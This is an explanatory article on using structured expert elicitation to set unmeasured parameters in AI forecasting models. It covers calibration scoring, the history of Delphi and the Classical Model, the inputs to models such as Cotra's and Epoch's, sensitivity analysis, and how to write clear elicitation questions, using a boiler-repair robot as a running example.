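# Structured expert judgment for AI forecasting parameters that cannot be measured directly

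## What structured expert judgment is

Structured expert judgment uses a fixed, documented procedure to get numerical estimates from specialists when measurements are missing. It is also called structured elicitation or expert elicitation. The nuclear safety community pioneered the methods because it needed probabilities for accidents that had never happened. Researchers in volcanology, public health, ecology and climate science later adopted them.

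AI forecasting has the same kind of gap. Suppose a forecaster is modelling when robots will be able to repair domestic boilers. One input to the model is the data requirement, the amount of training data a system needs to reach a given level of skill. Nobody has trained such a robot, so the data requirement has not been measured. The forecaster can look at how much data other robot skills took and how boiler repair differs from them, but eventually has to choose a number. A parameter is any number that a forecasting model needs as an input, and AI modellers usually guess the ones that haven't been measured.

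Structured expert judgment and a modeller's guess are both expert judgments, but they differ in procedure. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, call a procedure structured if it uses more than one expert, avoids free-form round-table discussion and asks questions whose answers someone could in principle check. Simola, Mengolini and Bolado-Lavin (2005), in *Formal Expert Judgement*, an overview for the European Commission, also include recording the experts' assumptions and reasoning so that outsiders can appraise them.

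Structured expert judgment suits quantities that an experiment could measure in principle but that are impractical to measure. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, repeat the example of how poisonous a new substance is to people. The speed of light is unsuitable because physicists can measure it, and the behaviour of a god is unsuitable because there is no relevant science to draw on. The boiler robot's data requirement seems similar to the poison example. A laboratory could train robots on larger and larger sets of demonstrations and note when they reached the stated skill, but this would be slow and expensive. Hanea and colleagues also insist that judgment should not replace data that someone could still collect, so if a cheap experiment would settle the number, the forecaster should run it.

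### Stating a belief as a distribution

A single best guess doesn't show how unsure the expert is. Two roboticists might both estimate that a robot needs 20,000 hours of demonstrations to learn a skill, one confident to within a factor of two and the other to within a factor of a hundred. A model that used only their guesses would treat them alike. Most modern elicitations therefore ask for a subjective probability distribution, which describes how strongly a person believes that a quantity lies in each part of its possible range. Once someone has defined the robot and the skill precisely, the number of hours needed is fixed but unknown, and the distribution describes what the expert knows about it.

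Few people could draw such a curve directly, so experts usually state a few points on it, called quantiles. A quantile is a value below which the truth falls with a stated probability. Suppose one of the roboticists gives a 5 per cent quantile of 3,000 hours, a 50 per cent quantile of 20,000 hours and a 95 per cent quantile of 400,000 hours. She thinks the truth is as likely to lie above the middle figure, her median, as below it. She sees a one in twenty chance that the robot would need less than 3,000 hours, and the same chance that it would need more than 400,000. The range between those outer figures is her 90 per cent credible interval. An analyst can fit a curve to the three points and run the forecasting model many times, drawing a new value from the curve each time, so that the forecast reflects her uncertainty about the input.

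### Calibration, information and overconfidence

One answer is little evidence of how well an expert makes estimates, so judging her takes a batch of questions. If the true figure turned out to be 500,000 hours, it would fall outside her range, but she had allowed a 10 per cent chance of that.

Suppose she gives 90 per cent intervals for ten quantities, the true values come in, and six of the ten intervals contain the truth. She should have expected about nine. Bad luck might explain the shortfall, and the size of that possibility is easy to work out. If her probabilities were right and the questions were independent, each interval would miss with probability 0.1, and the chance of four or more misses would be

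$$P(\text{4 or more misses}) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.1^{k}\, 0.9^{10-k} \approx 0.013,$$

or about one in eighty. Colson and Cooke go through the same case and give the neighbouring values: 0.07 for three or more misses and 0.002 for five or more. So a good expert will run into three misses now and then, while four are hard to put down to luck.

Calibration is how closely an expert's stated probabilities match how often the expert turns out to be right. The roboticist is poorly calibrated, and her error is the usual one, overconfidence. Her 90 per cent intervals contained the true value only 60 per cent of the time.

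To be useful, an expert must be informative as well as well calibrated. If someone answered every question about training data with "between one hour and a trillion hours", the true value would almost always fall inside the interval, but the answer would tell the forecaster nothing. Colson and Cooke give the example of estimating the share of a population exposed to some hazard. If two experts are both well calibrated, an interval from 0.05 to 0.10 is worth much more than one from 0.03 to 0.90. The information score measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are, whether or not they are right. Roger Cooke, the mathematician behind much of this work, wrote in the magazine Resources that scores for accuracy and information correlate negatively, so experts with narrow intervals tend to be less accurate.

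O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, cites studies of overconfidence in which perhaps as few as 65 per cent of people's 95 per cent intervals contained the truth. He suggests that experts may feel pressure to look knowledgeable, or may start from a best guess and not move far enough away from it. Researchers may also contribute to the effect by unconsciously picking quantities with surprising values. People also seem to have trouble telling one high probability from another. O'Hagan asked participants on a training course for an upper limit on the time a taxi would take to reach Heathrow. Half of them first gave a limit they were 95 per cent sure of, and the other half first gave one they were "almost sure" of. Both groups averaged about 90 minutes. O'Hagan notes that this was one small sample, but it suggests that people often use "95 per cent" to mean no more than "very likely".

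Professional panels also do badly. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) gathered 49 studies in which 516 experts answered questions with known answers. Only 133 of them, about a quarter, passed a conventional 5 per cent test of statistical accuracy, the kind the roboticist fails with her four misses. Some of the failures may not be due to overconfidence, since an expert whose medians are always too low can also fail. But these experts were answering questions from their own fields, so the result is a reason to be cautious about any parameter that rests on one person's interval.

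### Questions with and without known answers

An elicitation can contain two kinds of question. A target question is one whose answer the organisers want and do not have, such as the boiler robot's data requirement. A calibration question, or seed question, is one from the experts' own field whose answer the organisers know or will soon learn, but the experts do not know. The organisers use calibration questions to score the experts.

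Colson and Cooke describe a study of invasive species in the North American Great Lakes in which nine experts answered 13 calibration questions and 41 target questions. The calibration questions were about 2006 figures, such as the weight of fish landed commercially, which official reports later supplied. Some of the target questions were about what the same figures would have been if ships had never brought foreign species into the lakes, and no report will ever answer those. The hope is that experts who judged the real catch sensibly will do the same for the hypothetical one.

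The questions used to score experts should come from their own field. Colson and Cooke advise against general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts do no better on them than other people, and their scores don't predict how well they will do in their own subject.

### From Delphi to scored experts

The field began at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force. In the early 1950s, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to destroy the United States. Four of the seven were economists, according to Heise's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) made the experiment public about a decade later. In the Delphi method, experts answered questionnaires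 in rounds, with controlled feedback on the group's opinions between rounds. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reported that their answers usually converged. But a group can converge on a wrong number, and early Delphi panels gave single guesses with no indication of uncertainty. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), a critique published by RAND, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

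The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 set out to calculate the probability of a nuclear core meltdown, an event with no history to count. Colson and Cooke regard it as the first attempt to standardise the use of expert judgment, and note that it revealed large differences between experts. An outside committee reviewed the study in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). Its members could not say whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the error bounds were "greatly understated". The $3 million study had the same fault as the roboticist. The regulator distanced itself from the study until the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that the study had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as significant contributors to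 the risk, and that both played a part in the accident.

Neither Delphi nor the Reactor Safety Study tested its experts against known answers. Cooke, with Max Mendel and Wim Thijs, proposed doing so in 1988 and developed the idea in a book in 1991. During the 1990s, the European Commission and the US regulator jointly studied uncertainty in nuclear accident models. *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999) describes the study's methods. *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base*, a later review by Cooke and Goossens, covers 45 expert panels, nearly all of which had answered calibration questions.

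### Five protocols

A named procedure for structured elicitation is a protocol. Five of them matter here.

- Delphi puts written questions to experts over several rounds and shows them an anonymous summary of the group's answers between rounds.
- IDEA, short for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate, has experts answer privately, discuss their differences and answer privately again, after which an analyst combines the second answers.
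- SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, takes experts through private judgments and a guided discussion to a single distribution that a rational, impartial observer of the discussion might hold.
- SSHAC takes its name from the US Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, and its guidance aims at a result that represents the whole expert community, including people who are not in the room.
- The Classical Model, which is Cooke's method, scores experts on calibration questions and gives the better scorers more weight in the pooling, that is, in the formula that combines their distributions into one.

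These methods overlap. O'Hagan treats IDEA as a version of Delphi with more discussion, and organisers can add the Classical Model's scoring to it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) already uses IDEA to set the parameters of AI risk models.

### Checking judgments about unknown quantities

People turn to experts when they don't have the answers, so they also lack what they would need to check the experts' judgments. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, the interviewer asked Harold Lewis, who had chaired the 1978 review of the Reactor Safety Study, whether the study's findings might be right with no way of measuring whether they were. Lewis replied, "That's exactly right."

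There is therefore almost no direct evidence of how accurate experts' answers to the target questions are. Colson and Cooke looked for cases where the true answers were later observed. They found two among the 45 older Classical Model studies and none among the 33 from between 2006 and March 2015. No one has shown which protocol is best, either. O'Hagan says this would require many genuine experts, randomly assigned to protocols, and enough quantities whose true values eventually become known to repeat the comparison several times. He thinks researchers have neglected the problem.

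The remaining evidence is indirect, and most of it comes from calibration questions. The simplest measure is how well an expert or a combination of experts scored on them. This measure alone overstates the performance of any method that used the same questions to choose its weights, so analysts hold some questions back for testing. With ten questions, for example, they can set the weights on eight, test the result on the other two, and repeat this for all 45 possible pairs. Cooke and colleagues ran this kind of test on their 49 studies and found that performance weights, which depend on the experts' scores, beat equal weights in 42.

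Some experts seem to be consistently better than their colleagues at stating what they know, at least across one set of questions. Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences between experts were just noise. For each question, they randomly reassigned the panel's answers to imaginary experts, so that each imaginary expert had a mixture of real people's answers, and they did this a thousand times per study. If the differences were noise, the real panel's average accuracy should have been in the top 5 per cent of the shuffled results in two or three of the 49 studies, but it was in 20.

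Neither test can show whether performance on calibration questions carries over to target questions. O'Hagan objects that the cross-checks use some known answers to predict other known answers, and never involve the quantities that people actually wanted. Hanea and colleagues, who favour calibration questions, concede that little is known about what makes a good one, or about how well experts extrapolate to neighbouring subjects. For AI parameters, the extrapolation looks large. A researcher who is well calibrated about the data behind existing systems may not be well calibrated about a boiler robot that nobody has built.

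Forecasting tournaments provide many more answers to check forecasts against. The Good Judgment Project drew on more than 3,000 people, and its questions resolved as events unfolded. It selected the top 2 per cent as "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accuracy. But Cooke points out in Resources that such tournaments ask for the probability of newsworthy events, whereas scientific panels estimate continuous quantities and feed them into models. A data requirement is a continuous quantity, so a good tournament record is evidence of a skill related to estimating it, but not of that skill itself.

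## Deciding which AI parameters to ask experts about

An elicitation takes several specialists' time, and a forecasting model can have dozens of inputs, so a forecaster has to pick a few to put to a panel. It helps to know where the numbers in existing models came from. Some came from published data, but many of the most influential were the judgment of the modellers or of an earlier modeller.

### Where the existing models got their numbers

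Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step. In her main scenarios, Cotra calculated the training requirement as

$$C = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}.$$

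Here $F$ is the number of FLOP the system performs per second of its own experience, and $P$ is the number of adjustable weights in its neural network. $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of training samples the system needs, which grows with the size of the network. $H$ is the effective horizon length, in seconds of experience per sample, which is roughly how long the system must work before it is clear whether a small change in its behaviour helped. This is almost immediate for a system that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that plans research projects.

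Cotra could base $F$ on estimates for the human brain and $\alpha$ on experiments with smaller networks, but nobody had measured $H$ for a transformative task. Her ranges for $H$ ran from one second to a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The requirement is proportional to $H$, so this input alone could change it by a factor of a billion.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, instead based its 2023 Direct Approach model on how well a language model can imitate an expert. Suppose a human judge has to tell scientific papers written by the language model from an expert's. The more text the judge needs to be sure, the better the imitation. Epoch chose an amount of text, $K$, at which it would count the imitation as good enough, and estimated the computation needed to reach that point. A person needs more text than an ideal statistical judge would, so the calculation also includes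 a slowdown factor, $s$, which is how many times more text the person needs.

Epoch's staff estimated $K$ and the slowdown factor in an internal poll. For $K$, they started from the length of a typical scientific manuscript and gave an 80 per cent interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (word fragments). The slowdown factor had a median of 53.1, a 15 per cent quantile of 9.84 and an 85 per cent quantile of 290. Epoch called the slowdown factor perhaps the most subjective of the inputs, because there were no reliable data on how quickly trained judges can spot a machine's text.

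The rest of the model magnifies these guesses. Epoch used a scaling law, a formula that relates a language model's prediction error $L$ to its number of weights $N$ and its training tokens $D$:

$$L = E + A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta}, \qquad \alpha = 0.34,\ \beta = 0.28.$$

$E$ is the error that no model could avoid. An ideal judge needs $K/s$ tokens, and that number is inversely proportional to the avoidable error, $L - E$. If the developer divides the computation between size and data in the best proportion, it follows that

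$$C \propto (K/s)^{1/\alpha + 1/\beta} \approx (K/s)^{6.5}.$$

Halving the slowdown factor raises the computation required about 90-fold. Going from the poll's 85 per cent quantile to its 15 per cent quantile raises it by more than nine orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Epoch later narrowed this spread, and one adjustment, made because the method gives an upper bound, reduced it to just under seven orders of magnitude.

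Epoch also polled its staff on three other inputs, including the eventual limit on algorithmic progress. It had polled them on the yearly rate of that progress too, but in July 2023 it replaced their answer with an estimate from a 2022 study of computer vision. The published study could largely supply the number the poll had asked for, but progress towards transformative AI might be faster or slower than progress in computer vision. Epoch therefore multiplied the rate by a "domain transfer multiplier", which also came from a poll and had a median of about two thirds.

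Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) added the effective compute gap. Effective compute is computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The gap is how much more effective compute AI needs to perform all of the economy's tasks than to perform 20 per cent of them. If the gap is small, AI goes quickly from automating 20 per cent of tasks to automating all of them.

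A similar input appears in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy. It expresses the gap as a fraction of the distance between the largest training run at the start of 2025 and the run needed for full automation. Epoch said that it had only weak evidence for this fraction. It supposed that AI would be able to automate a substantial share of tasks after another decade of growth in computation, at about $10^{30.5}$ FLOP. Full automation would take $10^{36.5}$ and the largest run so far had taken about $10^{25.7}$, so the fraction was

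$$\frac{36.5 - 30.5}{36.5 - 25.7} \approx 0.55.$$

$10^{36.5}$ is a rough central estimate from Cotra's report. Davidson's median requirement, $10^{36}$, came from the same method. If these three models give similar dates, it is partly because they rely on the same guess.

The other inputs to *GATE* vary in quality. The size of the world's labour force comes from the World Bank. The estimate of returns to software research relies heavily on a study of the chess program Stockfish, which had by far the best data. Epoch AI made three rough arguments about the maximum possible gain from better algorithms, which gave estimates of about ten, twelve and four more orders of magnitude. It labelled the number highly speculative and let users choose any value from 50 to $10^8$, a range that excludes the two higher estimates. Epoch also warns users that the model's quantitative predictions are unreliable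 and are not Epoch's forecasts.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) used a benchmark instead of the comparison with the brain. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the coding tasks that AI can complete by how long they take people. The project extrapolated this "time horizon" and guessed how long it would have to be for AI to replace a company's whole coding staff. It said that only some of the model's values had an empirical basis and called the rest "intuitive guesses".

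Those guesses changed quickly. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo had cut his median for the required time horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By August the team doubted that any finite time horizon corresponded to full automation. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding.

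In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a research speed-up of 1.7. Their most aggressive forecast had given that value less than a 4 per cent chance. They then kept only the simulations that matched the new figure, in which the median date for an AI that could replace the best human researchers was February 2027. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that such an AI would arrive before 2029.

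### Which inputs have data

*AI Futures Model* and *GATE* both contain a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research on AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when this loop would make progress keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 per cent. In simplified notation, the condition is

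$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The return to research, $r$, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because both seemed to triple every year. The last term, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, is how strongly capabilities respond to better algorithms. They estimated it at 6.5, using an Epoch index that combines many benchmarks. The middle term, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is how much research effort rises when the index rises by one point. They had "almost no evidence" for its value, so they calculated how large it would have to be for progress to keep accelerating, and found a threshold of about 15 per cent per point.

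They compared this threshold with a rough estimate based on Anthropic, where engineers reported working about four times as fast with AI, after a gain of roughly 16 index points since the company launched its coding agent. Since $4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$, each point corresponded to a speedup of about 9 per cent, which is below the threshold. They thought the fourfold figure was probably too high, but also that the gain per point was rising.

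They also listed what data existed for each input and what they would like to have.

| Input | Existing data | Data the authors want |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Threefold a year for initial training; 3.5-fold or tenfold for the whole process | Training compute of models since 2024 |
| Researchers' share of spending, and growth | Total staff growing two- to threefold a year; salaries about a third of model costs | Staff by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers |
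| Compute for experiments | About 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 | Spending by type of research, over time |
| Compute for running AI researchers | None | Spending by type of research, over time |
| Total research spending | Compute spending at several companies, but no series over time | Annual totals and a suitable price index |
| Substitution between labour and experimental compute | Inconclusive | Randomised experiments, or a survey of managers |
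| Value of a better model relative to more copies of it | An exponent of 0.15–0.3, from two older studies with different tasks | A broader study on public benchmarks |
| Effect of AI on researchers' productivity | Self-reports of 1.4–2 times and about 4 times | A randomised trial of extra capability |
| AI's ability to do research alone | Benchmark results with no common scale | Performance on real training problems |
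| AI's strengths and weaknesses in research | Mixed studies of ideas and execution | Interviews with company staff |
| Response of capabilities to better algorithms | About 6.5 | Estimates at several scales |
| Change in that response over time | No direct estimate; probably near zero | Estimates across a wide range of compute |

A supplementary list covers the wider economy and training data. The paper found few estimates of what companies spend on data and little direct evidence on how capabilities affect GDP.

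### How far compute can replace researchers

A company with millions of AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips can keep speeding up its research if compute and labour are good substitutes, but if they are complements, the shortage of chips will hold the researchers back. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to determine which is the case in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using changes in the relative prices of compute and labour. The two came out as substitutes in one version of their model, but as complements in a version that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments.

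The ideal experiment would give teams random amounts of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues consider this expensive. A cheaper version would use AI labour instead of people. They also propose a still cheaper option, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same compute, with twice the compute and the same researchers, and with twice as much of both. Of the items on their list, this one most resembles an expert elicitation.

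It is possible to work out how precise the managers would have to be. Economists often describe two inputs with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function:

$$R = \left(a L^{\rho} + (1-a) E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},$$

where $L$ is labour, $E$ is experimental compute, $a$ is labour's share of spending and lower values of $\rho$ mean stronger complements. Take $a$ as a third. As $\rho$ approaches zero, the function becomes the Cobb–Douglas form, $R = L^{a}E^{1-a}$. Doubling the researchers then multiplies research effort by 1.26 and doubling the compute multiplies it by 1.59. The product is 2, the same as from doubling both. With $\rho = -1$, the figures are 1.20 and 1.50 and the product is only 1.80. Comparing A × B with C therefore reveals how complementary the inputs are, even if progress has diminishing returns to effort. But a manager would have to distinguish a 20 per cent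 gain from a 26 per cent gain, which seems a lot to ask. With $\rho = -5$, a severe bottleneck, the product is 1.33. The survey could probably detect that, but not much finer differences.

Similar assumptions affect estimates of today's research speed-up. In analysing how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) treated research as a combination of code and everything else. In the Cobb–Douglas version, if coding takes half of researchers' time and becomes four times as productive while nothing else improves, output rises by a factor of $4^{0.5} = 2$. With the same division of time and $\rho = -1$, it rises by a factor of only 1.6, and the two results would still differ if the coding gain were measured perfectly.

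### What a transfer rate measures

A robot that has learned to repair washing machines might need fewer demonstrations to learn to repair boilers. To put a number on this, a forecaster can use the definition in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021). They trained some language models on ordinary text and then on Python code, and others of the same size on Python alone. The "effective data transferred", $D_T$, is the extra Python that a model starting from scratch would need to match the one that had read text first. When Python was scarce, they found

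$$D_T = k\, D_F^{\,\alpha}\, N^{\beta},$$

where $D_F$ is the amount of Python in characters and $N$ is the number of weights. These exponents are separate from those in Epoch's formula. For text to Python, $k$ was about 19,000, $\alpha$ about 0.18 and $\beta$ about 0.38.

The transfer rate is then $D_T/(D_T + D_F)$, the share of the data needed in one domain that training in another replaces. For a network with 100 million weights and 10 million characters of Python, the formula gives a $D_T$ of about 380 million characters and a transfer rate of 97 per cent. With 100 million characters of Python, the rate is about 85 per cent. The transfer rate from text to code therefore depends on the size of the model and the amount of data in the new domain, so a question to experts has to state both.

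The transfer rate also depends on the domains involved. Matthew Barnett's *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) added a "transfer gap" to the formula, a part of the error that more training in the first domain cannot remove, and found that it varied considerably between datasets. In robotics, *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) pooled data from 22 kinds of robot. Where a laboratory had little data of its own, a model trained on the pool succeeded about 50 per cent more often than the laboratory's original method. This is encouraging for the boiler robot, but it is a gain in success rate. Converting it to a transfer rate would require knowing how much extra data from the laboratory's own robot would have produced the same gain.

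### Four kinds of missing data

Different inputs lack data for different reasons, and not all of those reasons call for a panel.

AI companies know some parameters that outsiders have to estimate, such as how much computation the companies use. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, relays a clarification from Anthropic that the total includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Outside experts might well have made the same overestimate as the public, because they had the same evidence.

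Errors in estimating the computation behind AI models also affect other inputs, such as algorithmic efficiency, which researchers usually infer from the capability that computation does not explain. If they overestimated computation more for recent models than for older ones, they underestimated how fast algorithms were improving.

A disclosure could also help estimate the middle term in Cunningham and colleagues' condition. One of their methods sets it equal to $\gamma S_K$, where $\gamma$ is the exponent of 0.15–0.3 in the table and $S_K$ is the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. With the other estimates unchanged, the total can exceed 0.15 only if $S_K$ is above about one half. Nobody outside the companies had data on that share, but Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since begun to report how the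 company allocates its compute.

People with access to private data don't always agree on a number. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A panel of people with access could still be useful, if they could publish their distributions without the underlying data.

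**Some parameters can be measured at a cost.** One is the slowdown factor, which Epoch could have measured by paying people to distinguish human text from machine text and counting how much they needed to read. Transfer rates between existing tasks and the substitution between labour and compute can also be measured, but doing so would cost rather more.

Some parameters, such as the research speed-up in a year's time, are unknown today but can be estimated later. These are good targets for a panel because the organisers can eventually score the answers.

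Some parameters have meaning only within a model. Nobody will ever observe an effective horizon length or the right value of $\rho$ for a whole company. These numbers summarise a complicated process in the terms of one equation, and an expert who rejects the equation has no sensible answer. The organisers should ask about something observable and infer the parameter from the answers. The survey of managers, for example, includes a question about doubling staff instead of one about $\rho$.

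An input can belong to more than one group. The boiler robot's data requirement is measurable at a cost today and will be observable later if a company builds the robot.

### Finding the inputs that matter

A sensitivity analysis shows how much a forecast changes when its inputs change. The simplest kind varies one input at a time across its plausible range and holds the others at their medians. Lifland and colleagues supply a convenient example in their August 2026 update, where they estimate when AI will fully automate coding at the leading company. They assume that the coding speed-up minus one grows exponentially. If the speed-up is $u_0$ today, full automation corresponds to $u^*$, and the excess over one doubles every $d$ months, the wait is

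$$T = d \log_2 \frac{u^* - 1}{u_0 - 1}.$$

Kokotajlo's medians were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required speed-up of 20. The alternatives below come from the same update. The low value for the present speed-up is roughly a lower bound, based on a METR study, and the high value is the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff.

| Change from Kokotajlo's medians | Months until full automation |
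|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Present speed-up of 1.04 | 44 |
| Present speed-up of 4 | 13 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 |
| Required speed-up of 32 | 25 |

Varying the present speed-up moves the forecast date by more than two and a half years, while raising the required speed-up from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. A forecaster who can convene only one expert panel should therefore ask about the present speed-up, or find a way to measure it, even though the required speed-up sounds like the hardest number to judge.

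Varying one input at a time can mislead when inputs depend on each other. For example, someone who thinks that AI barely helped a year ago and helps a great deal now must also believe in a short doubling time. A fuller analysis draws all the inputs from a joint distribution, runs the model thousands of times, and measures how much the spread of forecasts narrows when each input is fixed in turn. An input will score low if it has a strong effect but a narrow range, or if it is very uncertain but barely affects the result.

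The forecaster should also check whether a plausible change in a parameter would reverse the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, but the highest estimate in their table is tenfold. If the tenfold estimate is right and research effort still triples, the return to research rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15 per cent to about 7 per cent. Their rough estimate of 9 per cent is then above the threshold, so the model implies that progress would keep accelerating. If the true productivity gain is also twofold instead of fourfold, the estimate falls to about 4 per cent and the model no longer implies this. Companies' own records could narrow the range of estimates for the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

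### When to run an experiment instead

An experiment is the better choice when it would cost less than a panel or narrow the forecast enough to justify the extra expense. It also has to measure the right quantity, and that has become harder to do for AI's effect on productivity. In an update to its trial with software developers, METR (2026) paid them $50 an hour to do half their tasks without AI. More developers than before were unwilling to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks that AI probably helped most, and METR regarded its result as a likely lower bound.

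In such a case the forecaster can use both methods. The trial supplies a measured value, and a panel that has seen this value estimates how much including the missing tasks would have changed it. This is a narrower question than estimating the productivity effect without a measured value.

The same division of labour suits the boiler robot. A laboratory could measure a learning curve and a transfer rate at small scale by training existing robots on 10, 100 and 1,000 hours of demonstrations of simpler repairs, with and without earlier training on other household tasks. The panel would then judge how far the curve continues and how much harder boiler repairs are.

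## Writing the questions

A panel's answers are useful only if all the experts answered the same question. Decision analysts check this by imagining a clairvoyant, someone who knows everything that has happened and will happen. A question passes the test if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means.

The question "How much data does a robot need to learn boiler repair?" fails the clairvoyance test because a clairvoyant would have to ask which robot, which repair, how often the robot must succeed, and whether data means hours, attempts or gigabytes. An expert who is unsure of these details will pick an interpretation and may not mention it. If two experts' estimates then differ a hundredfold, the forecaster can't tell whether they disagree about robots or interpreted the question differently.

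### Two vague questions, rewritten

Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, advise stating details such as the time, place, unit and method of investigation. For the boiler robot, the result might be:

> A laboratory trains robot R, using version V of its control software as released on 1 January 2027. The training data are recordings of people using the robot, by remote control, to replace the circulation pump in domestic gas boilers. The laboratory adds recordings 100 hours at a time and tests the robot after each addition. How many hours of recordings will it have used when the robot first replaces the pump in at least 90 of 100 test boilers, without help and in under two hours each? The test boilers are in British homes that do not appear in the recordings. The hours of recordings include failed attempts but not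 pauses.

A real questionnaire would give names for R and V. Even then, the question doesn't allow for the possibility that the robot never manages 90 out of 100, however many recordings it gets. An expert who thinks this might happen could answer with a huge number or ignore the possibility. It is better to ask first for the probability that the robot reaches 90 out of 100 within, say, ten million hours, and then for the number of hours if it does.

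The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers to a two-part question. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and the year they expected this if it happened. To count as AGI, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the job's useful non-physical tasks, and cost at most five times as much as human labour. The median expert put the probability at 80 per cent, and the median date was 2050. A clairvoyant could say for certain whether most of the panel will agree, even if people might still argue over the definition of AGI, but experts answering the question have to forecast one another's opinions as well as AI.

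"How well do skills transfer?" needs more repair. The transfer rate compares two amounts of data, so the forecaster can fix one and ask for the other:

> Two laboratories carry out the training described above. The first needs 20,000 hours of boiler recordings. The second begins by training its robot on 2,000 hours of recordings of washing-machine repairs. How many hours of boiler recordings will the second laboratory need?

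If an expert answers 5,000 hours, her transfer rate is $1 - 5{,}000/20{,}000$, or 75 per cent. The rate can depend on the amount of data, so the forecaster might repeat the question, giving the first laboratory 2,000 hours and then 200,000.

Asking for the two laboratories' figures separately would lose information about how the expert's uncertainties are related. Suppose her medians are 20,000 and 5,000 hours, and she is 90 per cent sure that each is right to within a factor of about five. If an analyst treated the two uncertainties as unrelated, the 90 per cent interval for the transfer rate would run from about minus 160 per cent to 98 per cent. But most of her uncertainty is probably about how hard boilers are, which affects both laboratories. With a correlation of 0.9 between the logarithms of the two figures, the interval narrows to 48 to 88 per cent.

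A question can pass the clairvoyant's test and still not produce the figure the forecaster's model needs. For example, the question may be about replacing a pump when the model needs a figure for boiler repair in general. Hemming and colleagues therefore suggest that the person who needs the numbers review the draft, along with at least two specialists, ideally from outside the panel. They also suggest asking no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work, and withholding background data until the experts have given their first answers, because people anchor even on irrelevant figures. The 20,000 hours in the transfer question could also become an anchor, so the question about the data requirement should come first.

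### Asking about quantities that someone could observe

Many practitioners ask experts only about quantities that someone could in principle measure, then infer the model's parameters from the answers, as Hanea and colleagues recommend. A roboticist, for example, has seen success rates and hours of data but may never have thought about the exponent of a learning curve. Someone may also be able to check her answer about a measurable quantity later.

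Suppose the forecaster's model says that the robot's failure rate $f$ falls with hours of data $D$ as

$$f = c\,D^{-\beta}.$$

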